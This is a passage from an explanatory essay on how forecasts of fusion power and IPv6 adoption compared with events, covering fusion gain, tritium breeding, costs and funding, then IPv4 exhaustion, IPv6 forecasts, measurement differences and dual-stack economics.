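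The best shot since then was on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13, according to the annual report of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. The yield had increased about 600-fold in under 12 years. The laboratory has since lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs worn optics. A planned upgrade to 2.6 megajoules could allow yields above 30 megajoules, a gain of about 12.

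### What a power station still needs

A power station has to sell more electricity than it uses. Wurzel and Hsu express the electricity sold, as a multiple of the electricity the plant uses to run itself, as

engineering gain = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

where a is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity, about 0.4 with a steam turbine, and b is the share of its own electricity that ends up as heating for the fuel. With typical magnetic equipment, b is about 0.7, and the plant breaks even on electricity at a Q of about 2.6. A laser plant with a 10% efficient laser needs a Q of about 24. Neither would earn any money at that point. For a practical plant, Wurzel and Hsu suggest a Q of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers, which would let it sell about three times what it uses. The best results so far are 0.63 and 4.13.

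A fusion plant also has to make its own tritium, which decays with a half-life of 12.3 years and hardly exists in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant supplying one gigawatt would burn about 160 kilograms a year. The usual plan is to surround the plasma with lithium, because neutrons can split lithium into helium and tritium. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and makes one neutron, so the plant must produce at least 1.05 tritium nuclei per neutron to cover decay and losses. That requires extra neutrons from other reactions and a lithium layer that covers nearly every side of the machine. The layer must also carry off the heat. Rafelski and Steinmetz call this combination the central unsolved challenge, harder than scaling up the existing experiments. No one has yet run a full breeding layer on a fusion machine.

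The walls must also survive neutrons from the reaction, which carry 14.1 megaelectronvolts each, several times the energy of typical neutrons in a fission reactor. These neutrons knock atoms in the steel out of place and make it radioactive. No test facility can yet expose materials to anything near the dose of these neutrons that a plant's inner wall would receive in a few years. A laser plant would have to fire many times a second and, according to Böhnlein and colleagues, get about 100 megajoules from every shot.

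Finally, fusion plants need buyers for their electricity. Böhnlein and colleagues, an energy economics group in Berlin, collected cost estimates from 56 publications and ran a simulation that drew at random from the range of published values. They estimated the levelised cost, the average price per unit of electricity that would cover a plant's lifetime costs. For mature plants it came to $114.60 per megawatt-hour with magnetic confinement, $110.30 with lasers and $143.90 for designs that combine magnets and compression, in 2018 dollars. These are lower than their figures for today's fission plants.

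Böhnlein and colleagues don't believe these numbers and advise policymakers to treat them with caution. Every input is an assumption about a machine that doesn't exist. The published studies assume that plants will run 75% to 90% of the time and take six to eight years to build. They also assume that costs will fall steeply as more plants are built. The mature costs imply a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the number built doubles, of more than 30%. Historical rates for fission plants range from 2% to 15%, and in some countries costs rose. Experts in a survey that Böhnlein and colleagues cite thought 8% to 20% feasible for fusion.

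The cost of building fusion plants depends heavily on the learning rate. Published estimates average $12,592 per kilowatt for a first magnetic fusion plant and $6,086 for a tenth. At a learning rate of 10%, the tenth plant would cost about $8,900 per kilowatt, nearly 50% more. Fusion might still find buyers at that price, particularly in countries with little room for wind and solar power. But the low published figures hold only if the learning rate is higher than 10%, so they are conditional forecasts, much like the dates.

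The triple product could rise 40,000-fold while the date for a power station kept moving later because a plant needs everything on this list, and its date depends on whichever item comes last. The triple product measures only one of these items, but it was the one physicists could measure, so they naturally judged their progress by it. In Takeda's survey, the expected wait for a demonstration plant was longest in the years just after the tokamaks' best results. One plausible reason is that people began to look harder at the other requirements once the plasma was nearly good enough.

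### The 1976 plan

The plateau began as American budgets were falling, and many fusion scientists think the two are connected. Their main evidence is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a 1976 plan from the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the US Department of Energy. The plan described five programmes, called logics, and gave a date for a demonstration plant under each.

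| Programme | Pace | Demonstration plant | Horizon in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Level-of-effort research | Never | |
| Logic II | Moderately expanding | 2005 | 29 years |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | 22 years |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 17 years |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | 14 years |

Logic I held spending at about the 1978 level, roughly $0.9 billion a year in 2012 dollars. The planners thought that at that rate physicists could study plasmas indefinitely but could not afford the large machines that lead to a power plant. The other four programmes needed annual budgets to rise to several times that amount, and the faster ones needed the money sooner. The planners used Logic III as their reference case.

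These forecasts were conditional on funding, and the planners put that condition in writing beforehand. In 1976, someone who knew only the moderate programme could have said that fusion was about 30 years away, but the same planners would have said 14 years with enough money.

### What Congress paid

For a few years the money seemed likely to come. The 1980 Act set a turn-of-the-century target, about two years later than Logic III's, and called for an engineering test machine by 1990. According to its findings, speeding up the programme would require funding to double within seven years, not counting inflation.

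The Act stated a policy, but Congress still had to vote the money each year. The magnetic fusion budget peaked at about $470 million in 1984. By 1987 it was back to about the same number of dollars as in 1980, which bought roughly a quarter less after inflation. By 1997 it was down to about $230 million. In 2012 dollars, the budget fell from around $0.9 billion in 1984 to $0.3 billion in 1997, and it has only partly recovered since. The 2024 budget of about $790 million is worth about $0.6 billion in 2012 dollars.

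Annual spending never rose much above the level at which the planners expected no plant at all, and from 1990 to 2012 it was around half that level or less. Paz-Soldan describes the funding as "sub-critical" and ties it to the price of oil. The energy crisis of the 1970s brought a surge of money, and budgets collapsed when oil became cheap again in the 1980s. For example, in 1986 the Department of Energy finished the Mirror Fusion Test Facility at Livermore, a large magnetic machine that cost $372 million, and shut it down before it had run any experiments.

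### Would more money have been enough?

The 1976 plan's dates depended on funding that did not arrive, so nobody can tell whether they were accurate. The same is true of any forecast whose condition was not met, even one with absurd dates. The plan shows only that officials who wanted a larger programme thought a funded one would deliver a plant in the 1990s, though supporters of fusion sometimes treat the missing funding as vindication.

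Events have tested one of the plan's forecasts, which was that a demonstration plant would "never" be built at the Logic I level of funding. Spending stayed near or below that level, and no demonstration plant was built. A cheap breakthrough could have proved the forecast wrong, so the result is some evidence for the plan. The evidence is weak, though, because a sceptic who thought fusion plants were impossible, or a century off, would have predicted the same outcome whatever Congress paid.

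The American budget also leaves out most of the world's effort. Europe paid for JET, Japan built a tokamak of similar size, and the Soviet Union had its own large programme. The US weapons programme paid for most of the laser work. If the whole world's spending is the relevant total, the funding shortfall looks smaller. A defender of the funding explanation can answer that national programmes duplicated one another and that none could afford the next step alone, which is why ITER has so many members.

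A harder problem for the underfunding argument is that the planners did not know some of the physics they would need. In 1976 the best tokamak was 900 times short of ignition. For a first plant to run in 1990, under Logic V, construction would have had to start in 1982, if it took the eight years that the literature in Böhnlein and colleagues' study typically assumes. The record triple product was still about 120 times too low that year. Physicists also identified the high-confinement mode in 1982, a state in which a strongly heated plasma suddenly holds its heat better. ITER's designers rely on that mode, but nobody could reliably calculate how much heating it takes to enter it until a group at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne published a model in 2026, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026).

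Early expectations for laser fusion were even further off. Kim Budil, director of the Livermore laboratory, told a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who proposed the method there in the 1960s, had predicted it would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million. Nuckolls had been working with a pencil and simple one-dimensional simulations. A budget based on his first estimate would have been far too small, even with a contingency fund.

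Paz-Soldan's side can reasonably reply that money buys the experiments that uncover the physics. Physicists found the high-confinement mode by running a well-equipped tokamak, and Livermore learned how much laser energy it needed by building bigger lasers. A better-funded programme would have met its surprises earlier. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the plan's dates. More money would have shortened the wait, but nobody in 1976 could have known by how much. Some steps also have to happen in order. A team can't design a sensible power plant around a plasma that no machine has yet produced, however large its budget.

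Projects that received their funding also ran late or missed their goals. ITER's planned start has moved back 18 years since 2006. The National Ignition Facility had a finished laser and a large staff when its managers ran a campaign to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, but ignition came ten years late. TFTR, the main American machine of its day, was designed to reach breakeven, a gain of 1, but its best gain was 0.28.

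Defenders of the funding argument point out that ITER and the Livermore laser were special cases. ITER's members divide the manufacture of its parts for political reasons, which makes delays likely, and Livermore built its laser chiefly for weapons research. Large projects of every kind also run late, but the 1976 programmes would have been large too, and there's no reason to think they would have escaped delays. If a plant due in 1998 had slipped by as many years as ITER's start has, it would have run in 2016, much later than the planners said but still ahead of anything the world has now. The calculation is crude, since ITER isn't running yet and may slip again, but it shows how the critics could be right about the plan's dates while Paz-Soldan is right that lack of money was the main cause of delay.

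Some critics go further and doubt that money would help on any useful timescale. The most extreme is Manheimer, a retired naval research physicist, who expects neither the public programme nor the start-ups to deliver pure fusion power this century. His paper, *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development* (Manheimer 2022), is openly polemical. The National Ignition Facility is some evidence against these critics' view, because its physicists missed their deadline but kept their funding and eventually reached ignition.

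### Private money since 2021

Investors are now running something like the experiment that Congress declined to fund. A chart in Paz-Soldan's article shows total funding of fusion companies rising from around $1 billion by 2020 to around $7 billion by 2024. The Fusion Industry Association counted nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, and Physics World reported a further $4.5 billion in 2026, for a total of about $14 billion. If roughly $13 billion of that arrived in the five and a half years after 2020, the companies have been raising nearly $2 billion a year in 2012 dollars, about twice the level of Logic I. The money is split among more than 50 companies, which have not yet spent all of it.

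Private companies have had modest results so far. Tokamak Energy, a British company, reached a triple product of 6.3 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, the highest that Wurzel and Hsu list for a private machine. That is about twice PLT's 1976 result and about 1/125 of TFTR's. Zap Energy's best result is 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and those of TAE Technologies and General Fusion are lower still. Wurzel and Hsu, who have both moved into the private side of the field, explain that most companies deliberately chose less proven designs because they expect those designs to lead to cheaper power plants.

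Public claims about fusion records are easier to judge when converted to energy. Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, reports that in August 2026 the Californian company Fuse announced a record of 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in a single shot. Even if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, the shot released less than 4 joules. The National Ignition Facility's best shot released over two million times as much.

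Most of the money has gone into machines that have not run yet, including SPARC. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque in August 2026, according to the US nuclear weapons agency NNSA (2026), which signed a cooperation agreement with the company. The government has started to pay some companies only when they reach defined technical targets.

If SPARC passes breakeven in 2027, it will end the tokamaks' 30-year plateau with private money, within about a decade of the company's founding. If it and several other well-funded machines fail for reasons of physics, the claim that money was the main obstacle will be much harder to defend. Success would not settle whether money was the main obstacle in the past, because SPARC's magnets use a class of superconductor that physicists discovered only in 1986. None of the five programmes in the 1976 plan could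 have built it in time to meet their dates.

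## What was predicted for IPv6, and what happened?

Forecasts about IPv6 are easier to check than forecasts about fusion, because several organisations publish daily figures on its use. Forecasters had to predict both when IPv4 addresses would run out and when IPv6 would replace IPv4. The designers of IPv6 meant the replacement to come first, so people often talked as if one date would answer both questions. The central supply of IPv4 addresses ran out in January 2011, within a range that engineers had given in the early 1990s, but nearly two years later only 1% of Google's users were reaching it over IPv6.

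### When would the addresses run out?

In April 1989, Mike St Johns told a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that IPv4 addresses would run out by 2000. In *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, Partridge (2019) recalls this as the first warning that the addresses would soon run out. The date was eleven years away, and the warning caused little alarm.

In a talk in August 1990, Frank Solensky projected that class B address blocks would run out by 1994. ICANNWiki, an encyclopedia of internet governance, gives the date as March 1994. At the time, organisations received addresses in blocks of three fixed sizes: class A, with about 16.8 million addresses, class B, with 65,536, and class C, with 256. A university with a thousand computers was too big for a class C block, so it took a class B and left most of it idle. Only about 16,000 class B blocks existed,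 and the internet was doubling in size every year. Solensky's date applied only to class B, which covered a quarter of all the addresses, though it is sometimes quoted as the year IPv4 was due to run out. Partridge thinks his talk mattered more than St Johns's because it moved the problem from ten years off to "basically right on top of the IETF".

In *IETF questions*, a message replying to Solensky, Vielmetti (1991) noted that estimates ranged from running out in 1994 to levelling off at 8,544 networks. Vielmetti added that only about 5,000 corporations were listed on US stock exchanges, which suggested a limit to demand. Growth that will level off looks much like unlimited growth in its early stages, and forecasters of IPv6 adoption had the same trouble almost thirty years later.

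The class B blocks did not run out on schedule. Bradner (1993) pointed out in *The end of the world?*, an August 1993 column for Network World, that the first predictions had them running out by then. Engineers had abolished the three fixed block sizes, so that an organisation could get a block close to the size it needed. They also set up regional registries, which gave out addresses more sparingly, and networks began to share addresses through NAT. Solensky's date was conditional on nobody doing any of this, and the condition failed partly because the forecast persuaded engineers to act.

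With those measures under way, an IETF group used past allocations to predict that the unallocated addresses would run out around 2008 to 2011, according to *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy* (2004), a presentation that revisited the question. Others at the time predicted a date as early as 2005. The central pool ran out on 31 January 2011 (Wikipedia, *IPv4 address exhaustion*), so the group's forecast, made more than 15 years ahead, was right, at the late end of its range.

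A later forecast, made with more data, did far worse. In September 2003 APNIC's Geoff Huston modelled the remaining supply from the growth of addresses in use on the public internet. He held demand constant at about 63 million addresses a year (3.75 blocks of 16.8 million) and projected that the regional registries would run out in 2037 (Huston 2005, *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy Revisited*). But demand rose as smartphones arrived and broadband spread, and allocated addresses grew by at least 168 million in 2011 alone. The projected date was about 25 years too late, while most errors in this subject are in the other direction.

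Forecasters predicted the exhaustion of IPv4 addresses well once it was close. An article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, predicted in about mid-2007 that the registries would start refusing requests between late 2009 and late 2011, most likely in mid-2010. IETF Journal's *IPv6 Deployment* gave June 2010 for the central pool, which was seven months too early, and cited models by another analyst, Tony Hain, that ranged from 2009 to 2016. *IETF Statement on IPv4 Exhaustion and IPv6 Deployment*, a draft written for the IETF in November 2007 (Narten 2007), gave the central and regional pools together at most three to four years. The central pool lasted a little over three years, and in April 2011 APNIC became the first registry to use up its general supply.

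Forecasts of when IPv4 addresses would run out varied widely, although engineers had their own version of the fusion joke. When someone on the IETF's mailing list asked in November 2004 how long people had been predicting windows of about five years, the reply, in the thread *How the IPnG effort was started* (2004), was "forever". The forecast horizon was 11 years in 1989, about 4 in 1990 (for class B blocks), more than 15 a few years later, 34 in 2003 and 3 or 4 in 2007. It changed as engineers changed the rules and demand changed pace, and eventually the addresses ran out.

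Even so, IPv4 addresses did not run out all at once. *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports that the central authority still has 768 addresses, because it must divide them equally among five regional registries and 768 is not a multiple of five. The registries had effectively used up their pools by the end of 2021, yet they still had 3.9 million addresses available at the end of 2025. Addresses can also be bought from other owners, and 33 million were bought this way in 2025. Huston estimates that more than 30 billion connected devices share some 3 billion public addresses. The shortage that was supposed to push everyone to IPv6 came on time, but it was much milder than the designers had expected.

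### Early hopes and the RTI forecast

Dated forecasts of the move to IPv6 are scarce for the 1990s. *Has IPv6 Peaked?*, a post on IPAM Worldwide's blog about managing internet addresses, describes bold predictions that the whole internet would migrate within a few years. Huston (2025), in *How We Measure*, remembers more caution. He writes that nobody thought the dual-stack stage would be quick to complete, though few predicted that the internet would still be in the middle of it 30 years later. Both accounts are recollections, and the forecasts can't be scored without their dates and wording.

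The first detailed forecast came in 2005. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had commissioned the research institute RTI to estimate what the transition would cost the United States. Gallaher and Rowe (2005), in *IPv6 Economic Impact Assessment*, relied mainly on 30 interviews with equipment makers, software companies, internet providers and large users. From these they drew four adoption curves and gave the year in which each would reach 30%:

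| What the curve measures | Year it reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| Network equipment on sale that supports IPv6 | 2003 |
| Internet software on sale that supports IPv6 | 2008 |
| Internet providers' networks with IPv6 switched on | 2010 |
| Users' own networks with IPv6 switched on | 2012 |

In their cost estimates, they assumed that an organisation would do most of its spending in the two years before it switched IPv6 on, and they estimated that spending by users would peak in 2013. Adding up their yearly figures for users outside government shows that 59% of the money would have been spent by the end of 2013, 81% by the end of 2015 and 99% by the end of 2020. On these figures, the typical American network would have switched IPv6 on in about 2013 or 2014, and nearly all American networks would have done so by 2020.

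The share of Google's users worldwide with IPv6 reached 1% on 20 November 2012, the year in which RTI expected 30% of American user networks to have it. The United States was ahead of the world average, but nowhere near 30 times ahead. RTI counted networks and Google counts people, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. The final part of RTI's forecast was also wrong. According to PING, APNIC's podcast, American use levelled off at around 50% in 2017 and has hardly moved since.

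Gallaher and Rowe did better on equipment. They expected most network hardware, operating systems and network software to include IPv6 within four or five years, at little or no extra cost, and the main operating systems came to include it. They wrongly assumed that people would turn it on about five years after they got it. They noted that nobody had yet found an application that required IPv6, so the forecast relied on demand that did not exist when they made it.

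NIST warned in a notice at the front of the report that the estimates were preliminary and the number of participants extremely limited. The report estimated the total cost at $25 billion, with a margin of error of plus or minus $22 billion.

The U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent, used RTI's work in its *Technical and Economic Assessment of Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*. Its task force expected a long transition, with pockets of IPv4 surviving after most users had moved, and advised against aggressive government action to speed up adoption by private companies. The task force's forecast has proved more accurate than RTI's curves, but it included no year by which it could be tested.

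### Deadlines for government and a plan for everyone

In August 2005 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to have their backbone networks using IPv6 by June 2008. Agencies largely met the deadline by showing that their backbones could carry IPv6 traffic, but they did not have to keep using it. In September 2010 the government's chief information officer told them to put IPv6 on their websites and other public services by the end of September 2012, but most federal websites still lacked it on that date. An order in November 2020 required agencies to run at least 80% of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone by the end of September 2025.

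The orders with deadlines in 2008, 2012 and 2025 became progressively harder to meet, so the later dates were not extensions of the first. The first order required a backbone able to carry IPv6, the second required public services that use it, and the third required equipment that no longer uses IPv4. The first deadline is also an example of how an organisation can meet a target without bringing about the change the target was meant to produce.

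In July 2008 the IETF published John Curran's RFC 5211, *An Internet Transition Plan*, which proposed a timetable for moving the whole internet to IPv6. Providers and organisations would prepare and run trials until the end of 2009. During 2010 and 2011 providers would offer IPv6 to customers, and organisations would add it to their public servers. From January 2012 IPv6 would be the normal service and IPv4 would be optional.

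By APNIC's measurements, IPv6 reached about 0.5% of users in 2012. Curran's dates were a plan, not a prediction, and nobody had the authority to enforce them. The plan was a sensible schedule for getting IPv6 in place before the shortage, since the central pool of addresses ran out in the middle of his transition phase, but almost nobody followed it.

### Fitting curves to Google's data

In 2012 Google began publishing a graph of the share of its users who connect over IPv6, with data back to 2008. Forecasters could then extrapolate from measured use instead of asking companies about their plans.

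In January 2014 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the internet's development, made one of the first such forecasts. In *Prediction*, Daigle and Getschko (2014) expected IPv6 to carry 10% of traffic to Google, Facebook and Yahoo by the end of that year. IPv6's share of traffic to Google had doubled from 1% to 2% in the year to September 2013 and had since passed 2.75%, so growth seemed to be speeding up.

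Their own numbers did not support 10%. A rise from 2% to 2.75% in four and a half months means doubling about every ten months, and at that pace the share would have been about 6% at the end of 2014, close to the actual 5.7%. To reach 10%, it would have had to double about every six months. The share first reached 10% on 31 December 2015, exactly a year late (Curtis, 2016, *Another Big day for IPv6*). Getschko (2016), in *Celebrating New Year 2016 with 10% IPv6!*, admitted that the forecast had been "wildly ambitious".

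The IPAM Worldwide blog fitted curves to the same data for years and, unusually, went back to check them. In February 2014 it fitted an exponential curve, which grows by a constant percentage, and a quadratic one, which bends upward more gently. For the end of 2016, the exponential gave 32.3% and the quadratic 12.5%, while the actual share was 16.8%. When the blog refitted both in July 2015, the exponential was still too high, at 25%, and the quadratic still too low, at 15%. The blog's *Half of Internet traffic will be IPv6 by 2020* (2017) replaced the exponential with a cubic, which can bend upward and later flatten, and concluded that Google would see 50% in the second half of 2020.

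The predicted date changed as he added data. His June 2016 fit put the 50% mark at about 2021, his 2017 fit put it a year earlier, and his July 2018 fit put it at April 2022. By 2020 the cubic was starting to level off, with its fastest growth in August 2018, and he wondered whether the internet might settle at a roughly even split between IPv4 and IPv6.

Christofer Flinta and colleagues at the telecoms company Ericsson had gone further down this road, as Flinta explains in CircleID's *Digging Into IPv6 Traffic to Google* (2019). Their first model, in 2013, was an exponential, which they abandoned after about a year. Then they tried a logistic curve, the S-shape common in studies of new technology:

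share = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date, L is the ceiling, m is the date at which growth is fastest, and k sets the curve's steepness. They fixed L at 100%. The data moved above and below the curve, so they added a sine wave to make it fit, but by early 2018 that had failed too. Finally they estimated L from the data and got about 28%. Google's figure was then 24.5%, and under the model it would be close to that ceiling by late 2022.

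The model did well on the usual tests. The curve explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, and about 85% in later months held back for testing. Ending the data at any of the previous 13 months gave a ceiling between 27.5% and 28.5%. But a logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so a ceiling of 28% means that growth peaked at 14%, a level Google's figure passed in 2016. The model projected the slowdown after 2016 as a permanent limit, and the stable estimates showed only that the slowdown had lasted through the months tested.

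Paul Wilson, then head of APNIC, objected that "the ceiling you have derived simply doesn't exist in reality". He pointed out that the United States had already passed 50%, so the world average could too. Flinta had allowed that growth might resume after a plateau, but saw no sign of it. In February 2020 he reran the model and got ceilings of up to 30.1%. He suggested that the market had found a balance between the cost of IPv6 and the cost of keeping IPv4 going. Later that year about a third of Google's users were on IPv6.

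Google's figure passed 50% on 28 March 2026, reaching 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). The table compares the forecasts with Google's measurements.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What Google measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daigle and Getschko, January 2014 | 10% by the end of 2014 | 5.7% then; 10% at the end of 2015 | One year too early |
| IPAM Worldwide, exponential, February 2014 | 32.3% at the end of 2016 | 16.8% | Nearly twice too high |
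| IPAM Worldwide, quadratic, February 2014 | 12.5% at the end of 2016 | 16.8% | A quarter too low |
| IPAM Worldwide, cubic, mid-2017 | 50% in the second half of 2020 | 50% in March 2026 | More than five years too early |
| IPAM Worldwide, cubic, July 2018 | 50% in April 2022 | 50% in March 2026 | Four years too early |
| CircleID, logistic, May 2019 | A ceiling of about 28% | About 33% in 2020, 50% in 2026 | Too low |

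The errors went both ways, so a general bias towards optimism cannot explain them all. Forecasters who assumed accelerating growth gave dates that were too early, and those who took a slowdown as the start of a ceiling predicted too little adoption. Both groups had extrapolated from the most recent change in the growth rate. The longer forecasts also missed by a lot relative to their horizons. The 2017 fit put 50% adoption about three years away, and it took almost nine.

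### Why the measurements disagree

The 50% figure depends on who measures it and on which day. Google's record day was a Saturday, as was the previous high of 49.56% on 21 June 2025. Google's figure follows a weekly cycle, probably because people at home or on their phones are more likely to have IPv6 than people on office networks. The average over a full week was therefore still a little below 50% when the headlines appeared.

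Other organisations report lower numbers. In April 2026 APNIC's figure was 42%, and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, reported about 40%. Cloudflare counts requests for pages and files instead of people, so a heavy user or an automated program weighs more than someone who goes online once a day. The Internet Society's figure was 43%, an average of APNIC, Cloudflare, Facebook and Google that combines different kinds of count.

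APNIC tests users directly by buying 25 to 30 million online advertisements a day. A small script in each one asks the user's browser to fetch one item available only over IPv6 and another available over both IPv4 and IPv6. The 42% is the share of users who can fetch the IPv6-only item. Some of them would still use IPv4 when both are available, because browsers use whichever connection responds first, after giving IPv6 a small head start.

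The gap between APNIC's and Google's figures comes mostly from how each combines its country results, according to Michaelson, who works at APNIC. Within a single country the two usually agree. But APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users, while Google's total depends on how many of its own users are in each country. Suppose two countries have the same number of internet users, with 70% on IPv6 in the first and 10% in the second. APNIC would report 40% overall. If the first country had twice as many Google users as the second, Google would report 50%.

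China is the largest gap in Google's data, because few people there can use Google's services. Including China would raise Google's figure from 50% to about 55%, if 77% of internet users there have IPv6, as the government says, and everyone else matches Google's 50%. China has about 1.1 billion of the world's roughly 6 billion internet users, so the total would be below 60% even if every user in China had IPv6. Jordi Palet, a network engineer commenting on Michaelson's article, guessed that including China would give between 65% and 75%, which is too high.

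China's figures also show why IPv6's share of users can differ so much from its share of traffic. 宫 reported that IPv6 reached 77% of users but carried only 34% of traffic. It carried 71% of the traffic on mobile networks and 32% on fixed lines. Assuming all data travels over one or the other, these figures imply that mobile networks carried only about 4% of it. A person with an IPv6 phone counts as a user, even though the television and computer at home, which move far more data, may still use IPv4.

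The gap was even wider at the Amsterdam Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another. IPv6 made up 2.3% of that traffic in July 2019, when about a quarter of Google's users had it. That figure was probably lower than IPv6's share of all internet traffic, because Google, Facebook and other large companies support IPv6 and send much of their data straight to internet providers or store copies inside the providers' networks. That data never crosses a public exchange.

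IPv6 adoption in Brazil reached 60% of users on 28 October 2026 by APNIC's count, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*. In China, IPv6's share of traffic rose by about three quarters of a point in six months, to 34.55% in June 2026. Its share on fixed lines had risen from about 4% to 32% over the previous five years. Half a year is too short to say whether growth there has stalled.

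### When would everyone have IPv6?

The simplest forecast extends the long-run trend. Google's figure rose from 10% at the end of 2015 to 50.1% in March 2026, or about 3.9 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 100% around the start of 2039.

Other trend lines are just as easy to draw. A reader commenting on Michaelson's article found that both Google's and APNIC's figures have grown by about 10 percentage points every three years since 2018. Google's two record days, nine months apart, differ by only half a point. The table compares these rates with Huston's line.

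| Data | Points per year | Date for 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2015 to March 2026 | 3.9 | about 2039 |
| Google, at the pace since 2018 | 3.3 | about 2041 |
| APNIC, at the pace since 2018 | 3.3 | about 2044 |
| APNIC, Huston's line from January 2020 | about 3 | late 2045 |
| Google, June 2025 to March 2026 | 0.7 | about 2097 |

The last row is not a reliable forecast, since it compares one Saturday in June with another in March. But it shows how much the result depends on the period chosen, and a similar slowdown led Flinta to propose his ceiling. The first four rows agree fairly well, but they share most of their data and are all based on a straight-line trend.

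A straight-line forecast assumes that the last tenth of users will switch as quickly as the middle tenth did. Adoption of new technologies more often follows an S-curve and slows towards the end. On an S-curve that levels off at 100%, growth would be fastest at 50%, which is about where Google's figure is now. But Google's figure gained nearly seven points in 2016 and has averaged about half that a year since 2018. A smooth S-curve to 100% therefore fits the data no better than Flinta's curve to 28% did.

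The world figure combines national ones, which tend to move in jumps. When one large provider switches IPv6 on, millions of people gain it within months, and its competitors often follow. India went from almost nothing to more than 70% largely because its mobile networks switched it on. Adoption can also stall halfway for years, as it has in the United States. Extending the world line to 100% assumes that new countries will keep starting fast enough to replace those that have levelled off, and that the stalled countries will eventually start growing again.

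Many countries still use little IPv6. Ford's national figures include 73% for France, 17% for Italy, 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt, and most of Africa and Central Asia is also far behind. Huston thinks that much of the growth needed to take APNIC's figure past 50% will have to come from Africa, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. Reaching 100% would mean that every user could use IPv6, but it would not retire IPv4. It would complete only the first of the two stages that the designers planned in the 1990s.

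## Why did the move to IPv6 take so long?

The internet's engineers had changed its addressing once before, in a single day. Huston, in *IPv6*, a set of slides from April 2026, recalls that the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, began with 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines. On 1 January 1983 its operators shut down every machine and restarted it with the 32-bit addresses of IPv4. Engineers call this kind of switch-over a flag day. When the IETF set criteria for a successor to IPv4 in the 1990s, it ruled out another flag day because the internet had become too large and too many separate organisations ran it.

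### Two systems that cannot talk to each other

Networks need dual stack because an IPv4 packet has only 32 bits for each address, too few for a 128-bit IPv6 address. A network that ran only IPv6 would cut its customers off from everyone still using only IPv4, so it cannot safely turn IPv4 off until nearly everyone else has added IPv6.

The IETF's criteria for the new protocol required a straightforward plan for the transition to it. Curran (2026), who sat on the panel that chose the protocol, told the NANOG mailing list that none of the candidates had one. The panel picked a winner anyway and left the transition to new working groups. Curran calls the result a "fiasco". Randy Bush, another engineer in the discussion, remembers that the plan was to use dual stack, which assumed a quick change, and that there was no backup.

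Engineers still disagree about whether a better choice was available. Eliot Lear argued in 2021 that there was no evidence that any rival design would have spread faster. Curran thinks the IETF should have waited for a candidate that met its own criteria. Waiting would have had a drawback, though. *The Hidden Standards War* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2019), an economic study of the transition, suggests that dual stack might have worked if networks had adopted IPv6 between 1994 and 1996. By 1998 too many people depended on IPv4.

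### Why it paid to wait

A network that adds IPv6 has to train staff, replace some equipment and maintain two sets of firewall rules. It gains no revenue, because customers reach the same websites as before. Kuerbis and Mueller point out that the network doesn't escape the address shortage, since under pure dual stack every machine still needs an IPv4 address. A network that stays on IPv4 loses nothing by waiting, because adopters keep running IPv4 to stay compatible with it.

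Dual stack can also hide faults. When an IPv6 connection fails, a device often falls back to IPv4, so neither the user nor the engineers notice that IPv6 is broken. Speakers from ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network and an early adopter, raised this problem in ARIN's *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (2026).

For years software makers, internet providers and websites each had little reason to support IPv6 until the others did. Curran foresaw part of the problem in 1994, when he warned the IETF that the new protocol might offer too little to compete with IPv4 and address translation. This was one of the better forecasts about IPv6, although it gave no date.

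Operating-system makers broke the deadlock by building IPv6 into their products, but this made matters worse at first. Computers that could use IPv6 were on networks that could not carry it, so engineers devised automatic tunnels, which wrap IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. The first popular method, 6to4, needed a public IPv4 address, so it did not work behind address sharing, and many firewalls blocked its unfamiliar packets. According to APNIC, 20% to 30% of its connections failed. Teredo, designed to work behind address sharing, failed about 40% of the time. Successful connections were often slower than plain IPv4, and IPv6 gained a bad reputation.

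### How address sharing removed the deadline

The shortage of IPv4 addresses was meant to force everyone to move to IPv6, but network address translation (NAT) let networks share one address among many devices instead. Besides an address, each packet carries a 16-bit port number that identifies the connection the data belongs to. A NAT device replaces the private address of each phone or laptop with the shared public address, gives every connection its own port number, and uses that number to send replies to the right device.

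In theory, the port numbers at both ends of a connection could extend an IPv4 address by as many as 32 bits. Huston estimates that in practice NAT has added about 20 bits of effective address space, which multiplies capacity about a million times. Today's ten or so devices per address use little more than three of those bits. Huston gives no derivation for the 20-bit figure, and one device often has many connections open, so the usable reserve is probably smaller. Even so, the address shortage no longer set a deadline for moving to IPv6.

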